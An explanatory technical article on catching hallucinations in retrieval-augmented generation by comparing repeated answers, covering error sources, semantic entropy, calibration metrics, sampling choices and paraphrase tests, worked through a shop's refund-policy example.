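# Detecting hallucination and low confidence in retrieval-augmented generation through answer consistency

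## How does a retrieval-augmented system answer a question, and where can it go wrong?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching documents and giving them, along with the question, to a large language model, which writes the answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2020. Companies use it when answers depend on material that wasn't in the model's training data, such as internal files or this week's news. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of many search pages, also use RAG. The documents reduce invented material in the answers, but RAG systems still produce wrong answers in the same fluent and confident tone as right ones.

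One way to catch errors is to ask the system the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. How well this can work depends on where in the system the error arose and on what counts as an error.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions using its help pages, and a customer asks how long the refund period is. The current policy page gives 14 days. The shop used to allow 30, and the old page that lists that period is still online.

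Before any customer asks a question, the system cuts each help page into chunks, often about a paragraph long, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a search query, which may be the customer's own words or a rewritten version with extra keywords. The retriever then returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the query's. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares each of these chunks with the question and reorders the list. The top chunks are the passages that software pastes into a prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone. The generator then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

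Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the process as a product. With Q for the question, C for the retrieved text and A for the answer:

P(A | Q) = P_φ(C | Q) × P_θ(A | Q, C)

Here φ stands for the retriever's parameters and θ for the generator's. P_φ(C | Q) is the chance that the retriever returns that text for that question, and P_θ(A | Q, C) is the chance that the generator writes that answer given the question and text. Their product is the chance of getting both this text and this answer, and the overall chance of an answer is the sum of these products over every text the retriever might have returned. Drawing more answers from the same passages tests only the generator, so if the retriever returned the old refund page, every answer will be generated from that page.

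### Where errors enter

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry and sorted its errors into 16 types, each tied to the step that caused it. In one example, the error began before the system started writing its answer. Asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave a vague answer about geography and climate because the retriever had given a low rank to the chunk with the answer. That chunk explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but it did not name the Philippines. The shop would have the same problem if its text were split so that "within 14 days of delivery" ended up in a chunk without the word "refund".

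Retrieval can also fail when the chunks themselves are good. A customer's question about getting "money back" may not match a page that only mentions refunds, and a question about two things may bring up passages on just one of them. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, ran BM25, a standard retriever that matches keywords, on two collections of financial questions and found that it often failed to get the right chunk into its top ten. They then tried keeping only the chunks whose retrieval scores looked trustworthy. This lowered the share of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that a judge model rated as consistent, from 59.7% to 49.5% on one collection and from 65.3% to 49.7% on the other. So when a retriever performs poorly on a collection, a high retrieval score is weak evidence that a passage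 is useful. A reranker can also remove a passage needed for the answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, the system had to compare two prison sentences, but the reranker discarded the chunk containing the eight-year sentence, and the answer wrongly named the defendant sentenced to four years.

If the passages don't contain the answer, the generator should say so, but it often makes one up. Leung and colleagues' system was asked which stock exchange a certain retailer trades on. The exchange wasn't in the documents, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system answered the New York Stock Exchange. When asked for a company's total liabilities, which were also missing from the documents, the generator combined an acquisition, a financing round and a few other sums with general financial knowledge from its training, and answered $85 million. Similarly, if the shop's assistant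 were given a page about delivery times that didn't include a refund period, it might produce one that is common in its training text.

Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents themselves out of their classification, so the shop's old refund page fits none of the 16 types. That gap matters to anyone running such a system. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) listed outdated information among the major accuracy problems in its test of AI assistants on news questions. A retriever that ranks by similarity won't necessarily rank the current refund page above the old one, since both cover the same subject in nearly the same words. If both reach the prompt, the generator needs a date or some other clue to choose between them, and the chunking may have cut the date off.

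The generator can also receive the right passage and still give a wrong answer. In an example from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission orbiting the Moon, although according to its own source the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) investigates the cause with attribution graphs, which map how parts of the input and the model's internal computation contribute to the output. The graphs for correct answers showed evidence combined in many steps and constrained by the question, while those for wrong answers showed a shallower path dominated by the passages. This suggests that some misreadings come from copying whatever is prominent in the passage without paying enough attention to what the customer wanted to know.

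Leung and colleagues' pipeline got 27% of 3,108 English questions wrong on DragonBall, a dataset about finance, law and medicine, and 25% of 4,946 questions about Wikipedia pages. An automatic classifier attributed 272 of the 832 wrong answers on DragonBall to the generator, 262 to retrieval, 239 to chunking and 59 to reranking. These counts are uncertain, because when the researchers reviewed 377 wrong answers by hand, the classifier matched their judgment of the responsible step only 57.8% of the time. They attributed 93 of the 377 to the generator and 161 to retrieval. By either method, most errors began before the generation step (two thirds by the classifier, three quarters by hand). Outright fabrication was the main fault in only 34 of the 832 answers, compared with 178 for misreading a passage.

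The generator's share of the errors depends on how good the retrieval is, and this pipeline was deliberately untuned. When the researchers split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share caused by the generator rose from a third to 54%.

### Supported answers and correct answers

An answer is supported if it follows from the retrieved passages, and correct if it is true. An answer to the refund question can be both, only one, or neither.

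| What the retriever returns | Answer | Supported? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy page (14 days) | 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| Old page only (30 days) | 30 days | Yes | No |
| A page about delivery times | 14 days | No | Yes |
| Current policy page (14 days) | 30 days | No | No |

A customer who is told "30 days" and returns the item on day 20 has the same complaint whether the number came from the old page or from the model's memory, but the shop needs a different fix for each. It can delete the old page in the first case, while the second calls for a better generator or a stricter prompt. The "14 days" answer, written from a page about delivery, is correct by luck and does no harm today. But because it isn't based on the policy, it would stay at 14 if the shop changed the limit to 21. The table leaves out the case where both policy pages are in the prompt, and "30 days" follows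 from one passage but contradicts the other.

Writers differ on which of these cases they call "hallucination". Hu and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the text in the prompt. By these definitions, "30 days" from the old page is a factuality hallucination even though it is faithful to the prompt, while the lucky "14 days" is true but has no basis in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) uses one word for both kinds, defining hallucinations as false or misleading information "unsupported by provided contexts or world knowledge". Vectara, a company that ranks models by "hallucination rate", has them summarize articles it supplies, so its ranking measures whether the articles support the summaries, not whether the articles are true. Two published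 hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, and a detector that does well on one kind of hallucination may be useless on the other.

### Grading a confidence score

A confidence score is a number that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be right. It might come from agreement among several answers to the same question, from the model's internal state, or from a separate checker. For instance, Geissler and colleagues train a small classifier to produce a score between 0 and 1 from the generator's attention values, which record how much weight the generator gives to each part of the prompt while writing. There are two separate ways to judge any such score.

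One test of a confidence score is whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In a set of five answers, three are right, with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. These form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answers at 1.0 and 0.9 score higher than both wrong answers, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. The right answer at 0.6 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which gives one more. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, which matters for scores that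 can take only a few values, like the share of five answers that agree.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, although the average score drops from 0.70 to 0.35 and the share of right answers stays at 60%. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated system marks as 80% certain, about 80% are right.

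A confidence score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer gets 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85, the AUROC is 1, yet an answer that a customer sees marked "85% certain" is always wrong. A score can also be calibrated on average but useless for telling good answers from bad, as when a system that is right 60% of the time gives every answer 0.6. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough graded answers, one can work out that 0.85 should be 0 and relabel the scores without changing their order, but relabelling can't separate right and wrong answers that share the same score. Ranking matters most when the system has to decide which answers to hold back, and calibration matters most when a person will read the score.

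Both measures depend on whether "right" means supported by the retrieved text or factually correct. Suppose a score is high whenever the assistant repeats the old page's 30 days. This counts in the score's favour if the evaluation labels answers by support, but against it if the evaluation labels them by truth.

### How often current systems get it wrong

Error rates for systems that answer from documents are easy to confuse with results from tests that give the model no documents. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026). Because this rate measures guessing from memory and excludes every question the model got right, it doesn't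 estimate how often a RAG system errs.

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, which a companion toolkit defines as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers and accuracy in 20%. The answers date from May and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that produced them. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which bears directly on the need for confidence scores.

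The 2026 figures mostly concern Google's AI Overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test on SimpleQA, a set of difficult, short factual questions. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and used its own checker to judge support. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited text. Another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. That claim could be a side detail, so these are not all lucky guesses like the "14 days" from the delivery page. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across versions, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share that were correct but partly unsupported rose from 37% to 56%. According to The Decoder, Google told reporters that the study had "serious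 holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches.

Xu and colleagues took real searches from Google's lists of trending queries in March and April 2026. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, check each claim against the full text of the cited pages. It found 11.0% unsupported. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The 11.0% figure may be too high, because the researchers did not collect social media and video pages, and because weather pages had changed between the overview and the check. If the social media and video pages backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%.

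*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse figure. The team sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimates that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a checkable citation (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). The subject probably doesn't explain the low figure, because health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' data, with 94.8% of claims supported, though from only 74 overviews. Differences in the questions and the checkers seem like better explanations. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and many described a whole medical situation, while a trending search is usually a few words long. Their classifier was also stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 54% and human coders accepted 67%, so they corrected its raw figure of 47.1% upwards. Xu and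 colleagues, by contrast, accepted claims that the sources supported only in broader terms. There is therefore no single unsupported rate for AI Overviews. Outsiders can also check only the pages Google cites, which may differ from the text Gemini had in its prompt.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against checklists written by physicians. For 2,065 of them, the checklist named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. The correlation between support and accuracy was only 0.01, and overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may be answering largely from memory, or that the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but their data don't show which. If either is true, a pipeline that retrieves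 passages first and then draws the answer from them is a poor description of the most widely used system of this kind.

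## How does agreement among repeated answers become a confidence score?

Most consistency checks follow the same steps. The generator first writes a main answer, the one a user would see, with little or no randomness. It then answers the same prompt several more times with more randomness to produce samples. A judge, often a smaller model, groups the samples by meaning. Finally, a formula turns the grouping into a score.

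The randomness comes from how the generator picks each token. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the refund answer depends on one token, and at temperature 1 the generator gives "14" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.3. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.84 and 0.16, and at 0.1 practically every draw gives "14". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a temperature of 0.1 for the main answer and 1 for ten samples.

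The method assumes that a model answers more consistently when it has the relevant information. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears so often in training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples will name different ones. In a RAG system, a retrieved passage can supply information that the model didn't learn in training. The shop's assistant should keep answering 14 days if the current policy page is in the prompt, but it may give a different number each time if the prompt contains only a page about delivery times.

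Comparing repeated answers can catch what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The check misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Answers can also disagree when none of them is wrong. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl (as of 2023). Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

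### Deciding which answers mean the same

The answers "14 days" and "You have two weeks to send it back" agree but share no words, so the judge has to compare meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other.

The test has to run in both directions because a detailed answer usually implies a vaguer one. "14 days, if the item is unopened" implies that there is a 14-day period, but "14 days" does not imply that the item must be unopened. A one-way test could group the two answers and hide a condition that matters to the customer. The entailment model also needs the question with each answer, since "14 days" is not a complete statement by itself.

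Ten answers form 45 pairs, which take 90 checks if each pair is tested in both directions. To reduce the number of checks, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group and start a new group if nothing matches. This shortcut assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin and colleagues point out that an entailment model's judgments may not be transitive. The model might match "14 days" with "about two weeks", and "about two weeks" with "two weeks or so, sometimes longer", but not the first with the last. The groups can then depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

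### Turning the groups into a number

Suppose the retriever returns both of the shop's policy pages, and the main answer is 14 days. Of ten sampled answers, seven are 14 days, two are 30 days and one is 28 days. All ten use the same passages, although a system could also change the search between samples.

The simplest score is the share of samples that match the main answer. With M samples,

share = (number of samples that mean the same as the main answer) / M

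In this example, 7 of the 10 samples agree with the main answer, so its share is 0.7. This is also the majority share whenever the main answer belongs to the largest group. If the main answer, generated at low temperature, had been 30 days, its share would be 0.2, even though a clear majority of samples agreed on a different answer.

Semantic entropy uses all the groups. If p_k is the share of samples in group k,

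SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy for the refund question is 0.25 (from the seven) + 0.32 (from the two) + 0.23 (from the one), or 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. High entropy means low confidence, so a system must reverse the scale to produce a confidence score.

This version uses only counts. When a model's provider also reveals token probabilities, p_k can instead be the total probability of the answers in group k, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-based version performed about as well.

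Lin and colleagues avoid a hard yes or no on each pair. They treat the m samples as points in a graph and connect each pair with a weight between 0 and 1,

w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji) / 2

where a_ij is the entailment model's probability that answer i implies answer j. The degree of an answer is the sum of its weights, including the one with itself. From this come a confidence score for each answer and an uncertainty score for the question:

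C(i) = (1/m) Σ_j w_ij

U = 1 − (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij

C(i) is an answer's average similarity to the whole set, and U is the average distance between two answers. If every similarity weight is 0 or 1, C for a "14 days" sample is 0.7, the same as that answer's share of the samples. U is 0.46, because 7² + 2² + 1² = 54 of the 100 ordered pairs match. The eigenvalue score, computed from a matrix describing the same graph, works as a count of meanings that can be fractional. With weights of 0 or 1, it equals the number of groups.

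Now compare this question with one where five samples say 14 days and five say 30.

| Split of ten samples | Share matching the main answer | Semantic entropy | Average distance (U) | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |

The 7–2–1 split is safer than the even split when measured by the share or the average distance, but less safe when measured by entropy or the eigenvalue score. The share does not depend on how the samples outside the largest group are divided. Entropy rises when those samples scatter, and the three dissenting samples in the 7–2–1 split contribute 0.55 of its 0.80. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common meanings that would produce the same value, which is 2.2 for the 7–2–1 split and exactly 2 for the even split. By this measure, the question with the 7–2–1 split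 has slightly more competing meanings, even though one is much more common than the others. The average distance depends on the squares of the group sizes, so small groups hardly affect it.

Lin and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty, which belongs to a question, and confidence, which belongs to a particular answer. An assistant deciding whether to show "14 days" needs confidence, so the share seems the better fit. In their experiments, scores for individual answers predicted correctness better than scores for whole questions. But they graded all the samples for each question, and a question-level score was bound to do worse because it gives right and wrong samples the same value. The advantage may be smaller when only one main answer per question is graded.

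### What the first tests found

The best-known results come from tests that mostly gave the model no documents. For SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, then labelled 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. They drew 20 samples per passage at temperature 1 and tried five ways of comparing each sentence with the samples. Asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence worked best.

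The SelfCheckGPT paper reports each method's area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most of the false sentences without flagging many true ones. Random flagging scores 73 because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and a version that uses an entailment model and needs less computation scored 92.5. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Identifying the accurate sentences was harder: the best version scored 67.1, compared with 27.0 for random selection.

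Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Comparing against a good document therefore worked better than comparing against the model's own repeated answers. This result matters for RAG systems because they already have documents to compare against.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in the same year. They tested OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 trivia questions without a passage (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions that came with the right paragraph (CoQA). Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers to a question contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got it wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. On CoQA, the averages were only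 1.8 and 1.3, which leaves less disagreement to measure. The supplied paragraph may explain only part of this difference, since the CoQA questions were also easier.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The datasets cover trivia, general knowledge, real Google queries, life sciences and school mathematics. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The 0.790 therefore doesn't measure how well the method works after retrieval.

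The 2024 paper also changed the formula to weight each group by its probability. The 2023 version averaged −ln p_k over the groups with equal weight. Applied to counts, that version scores a 9–1 split at 1.20 and a 5–5 split at 0.69, so a single stray answer indicates more uncertainty than an even division. The standard form gives the 9–1 split 0.33. The older form is still in use. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives it as the definition of semantic entropy. The paper also reports that improvements claimed for such scores without retrieval don't hold when the prompt includes documents.

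Results on newer models have been much weaker. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 across seven sets of 30 to 200 questions and tasks. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, and on four of the sets it was within 0.02 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across their datasets, 39% to 99% of the questions with a hallucinated answer had all their samples in one group, which forces the entropy to zero. On GPT-5.4, a score based on token probabilities did better than standard entropy on all seven sets, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81. The sets are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume an AUROC of 0.79 for a current model without testing it.

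### Choosing the temperature

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples repeat the main answer, and comparing them gives no information about confidence. If it is too high, the model makes mistakes that it wouldn't make in the main answer. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later used 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference.

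*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) supports the later view. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.816 at temperature 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1.0. SelfCheckGPT gained slightly more from the higher temperature, rising from 0.842 to 0.874, and the degree score rose from 0.850 to 0.870. However, lower temperatures do make more errors look safe. In *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty, more of the Mistral models' hallucinations looked certain when sampled at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

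Confidence scores can change with temperature even when AUROC stays stable. In the single-token example, a generator that produces "14" in 70% of samples at temperature 1 produces it in 84% at 0.5. If the shop showed only answers with a share of at least 0.8, it would typically withhold this answer at temperature 1 and show it at 0.5. Anyone who changes the temperature therefore has to reset the threshold.

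### How many samples are enough?

Ten samples is the usual number, but fewer can help. Lin and colleagues found that three were enough to improve accuracy a great deal when the system could decline the questions it was least certain about. In SelfCheckGPT, the gains shrank as samples were added, and going from 4 to 20 samples raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.765 to 0.783.

Unanimity among a few samples is weak evidence, however. If one sample in ten would give a different answer in the long run, five samples still all agree 59% of the time, and ten samples 35% of the time. Entropy has the same problem, because meanings missing from the samples add nothing to it. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the usual method with ten samples underestimated entropy on average, compared with an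 estimate from 100 samples that also used token probabilities.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of those meanings appear just once, the estimated total is

k × n / (n − f)

For the 7–2–1 split, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. For the 5–5 split, it stays at 2 because no meaning appears only once. A standard entropy correction based on the same idea raises the first split from 0.80 to 1.00 and leaves the second at 0.69. Entropy therefore rates the first split as even less certain than the second, although the first has the larger majority share.

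McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with the eigenvalue score and tested the result on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. On biomedical questions, many of which have several right answers, the mean squared error of the entropy estimate fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. On HotpotQA, where the prompt included supporting text, the error started much lower and fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45. But a more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily better at finding errors. In their comparison of detectors, simple estimates of the number of meanings did as well as or better than most of the more elaborate scores.

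Two other papers address the same shortage of samples. *SENECA* (2026) offers another entropy estimator for small samples, which was more accurate than existing ones in numerical experiments on 72 distributions. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps drawing answers until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so it can use fewer samples on easy questions and more on doubtful ones.

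### When the judge groups answers wrongly

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's judgments by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Errors at that rate can still change a score considerably. If three of the seven "14 days" samples add "from delivery" and the entailment model puts them in a separate group, the split becomes 4–3–2–1, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, and the share falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the model instead groups 14 and 30 days together, the split becomes 9–1, and the answer looks much more reliable than it is.

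Farquhar and colleagues report that Llama 2, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge treated these as different answers, which raised the entropy, and a correct answer was wrongly marked as a confabulation. Whether such a distinction matters depends on the question. "14 days" and "14 days from delivery" are the same answer for a customer who wants a rough idea, but not for one working out the deadline.

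Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that the opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, is also common. They grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, with a fixed cut-off, instead of using an entailment model. On a set of financial texts full of easily confused names, standard entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a form of entropy that used the same similarities without the cut-off reached 0.75. On handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.50 and 0.77. The samples evidently differed in useful ways, but the cut-off had merged them. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, the version without a cut-off scored only 0.47 and 0.58, so softer grouping doesn't reliably fix the problem.

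More samples can partly make up for a poor judge. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves how many are necessary when the judge's error rates are known. With K possible meanings (three or more), the number of answers must grow faster than

Δ^(−(2K−2)/K)

where a smaller Δ stands for a less informative judge. For three meanings the exponent is −4/3, so halving Δ calls for roughly 2.5 times as many answers. The proof doesn't cover verdicts that depend on one another, and real mistakes often do. A judge that separates "1998" from "1 October 1998" once will probably do so every time, and extra samples won't correct that.

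### Comparing facts and reasoning

Short answers are easy to group because each makes one claim. A longer answer might say that the customer has 14 days, that the item must be unused and that the shop pays the postage. If another sample repeats the first two points but says that the customer pays the postage, classifying the two answers as the same or different would miss either the error or the agreement.

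Several methods therefore compare claims. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) divides the number of claims that two replies share by the total number of distinct claims in the two. The two refund replies share two of four distinct claims, so their agreement is 0.5. With five samples at temperature 0.7, this score had an AUROC of 0.638 on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Semantic entropy did worse on the same answers and tended to score correct answers as less reliable than wrong ones.

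Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, 45 of them false. A model wrote six questions for each claim, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. It took 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in all, and the researchers named poorly targeted questions as the main source of error. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) use a similar method, ConFactCheck, that needs fewer model calls. They ask about key facts in the answer and check whether the replies agree, within one model and across different models. They report higher accuracy than other methods that work under similar limits.

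Checking facts one at a time can miss an error in how they fit together. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity. He won the prize and proposed the theory, but the prize was for something else. The method breaks each reply into triples such as (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize) and links them in a graph, so that comparing each fact also takes into account the facts around it. It also has a language model try to reconstruct each triple from its parts, so that a fact isn't penalized just because another reply left it out.

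When models write out their reasoning, it can be compared along with their final answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which three of four final answers named New York City, but the reasoning behind them differed and contained false claims. In the shop example, one sample might reach "14 days" by quoting the current policy and another by recalling what shops usually allow. A check of only the final answers would count these as full agreement.

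Their method, RACE, first uses a small model to cut each reasoning text down to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds up four scores:

- how often the steps behind the main answer conflict with the reasoning in the samples
- how much the final answers vary, using a refined form of semantic entropy
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- how many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning disappear when it is cut down

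With five samples at temperature 1, RACE reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on HotpotQA across six reasoning models. Its answer-only component scored 0.74 to 0.78. Comparing the full reasoning texts gave only 0.54 to 0.66, apparently because they contain so many false starts. On SQuAD with the model QwQ-32B, however, RACE scored 0.77, below the 0.80 of ordinary semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues leave the use of RACE in RAG systems to future work.

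## Should the system vary the wording, the documents or the whole search?

The ten samples for the refund question all used the same two passages, so comparing them can't show whether the answer depends on which passages the search returned. To test that, the system has to change something before it generates the answer.

### What to change, and what each change can reveal

| What changes | Example in the shop's assistant | Failure it can reveal |
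|---|---|---|
| The user's wording | "How long is the refund period?" becomes "How many days do I have to get my money back?" | The answer depends on how the customer happened to phrase the question |
| Only the search query | The generator still sees the customer's question, but the retriever gets different keywords | The search finds the right page only for certain words |
| The set or order of passages | The software drops the old policy page or moves it to the end | The answer rests on one passage, or on whichever comes first |
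| The content of a passage | An edited copy of the policy page gives 21 days | The answer comes from the model's memory and not from the page |
| A step in a longer search | The system discards what it found and searches again | Later steps build on an early mistake |

Editing a passage differs from the other changes because a good answer should sometimes change with it. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) tests this with only those questions that a system got wrong without documents and right with them, so the correct answers had to depend on the documents. The researchers altered the retrieved text, and a judge model decided whether the facts needed for the answer were still intact. The answer should stay the same if they were and change if they were not. For example, if a page is edited to say 21 days and the assistant still answers 14, its answers are consistent but it is ignoring its source.

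Rewording a question can also change how much a system searches. Adaptive RAG systems decide for each question whether to retrieve and how many times. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) compares both the answers and the number of retrieval and model calls across rewordings. Two answers to the refund question could disagree because one phrasing triggered a search and the other didn't.

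### How much disagreement comes from retrieval?

When a reworded question gets a different answer, the retriever may have returned different passages, or the generator may have reacted to the new wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, separates the two causes. The researchers had a large model write five paraphrases of each question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each paraphrase from five Wikipedia passages, with no randomness in generation.

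They measured retriever consistency by the overlap between the passages that two paraphrases bring up:

overlap = (passages found by both) / (passages found by either)

If two paraphrases return five passages each and share two, the overlap is two of the eight distinct passages, or 25%. The researchers used a judge model to check whether each pair of answers conveyed the same information. They did this once with a separate search for each paraphrase, and once with every paraphrase using the passages found for the original question.

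| Dataset | Passage overlap | Answers agree, separate searches | Answers agree, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

On every dataset, more than half of the disagreement remained when the paraphrases shared the same passages. On TriviaQA, for instance, 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed when each paraphrase had its own search, and 11.5% disagreed when the passages were shared. A team that only rewords the user's question therefore can't tell whether to fix its retriever or its generator, but it can find out by running the paraphrases a second time with fixed passages.

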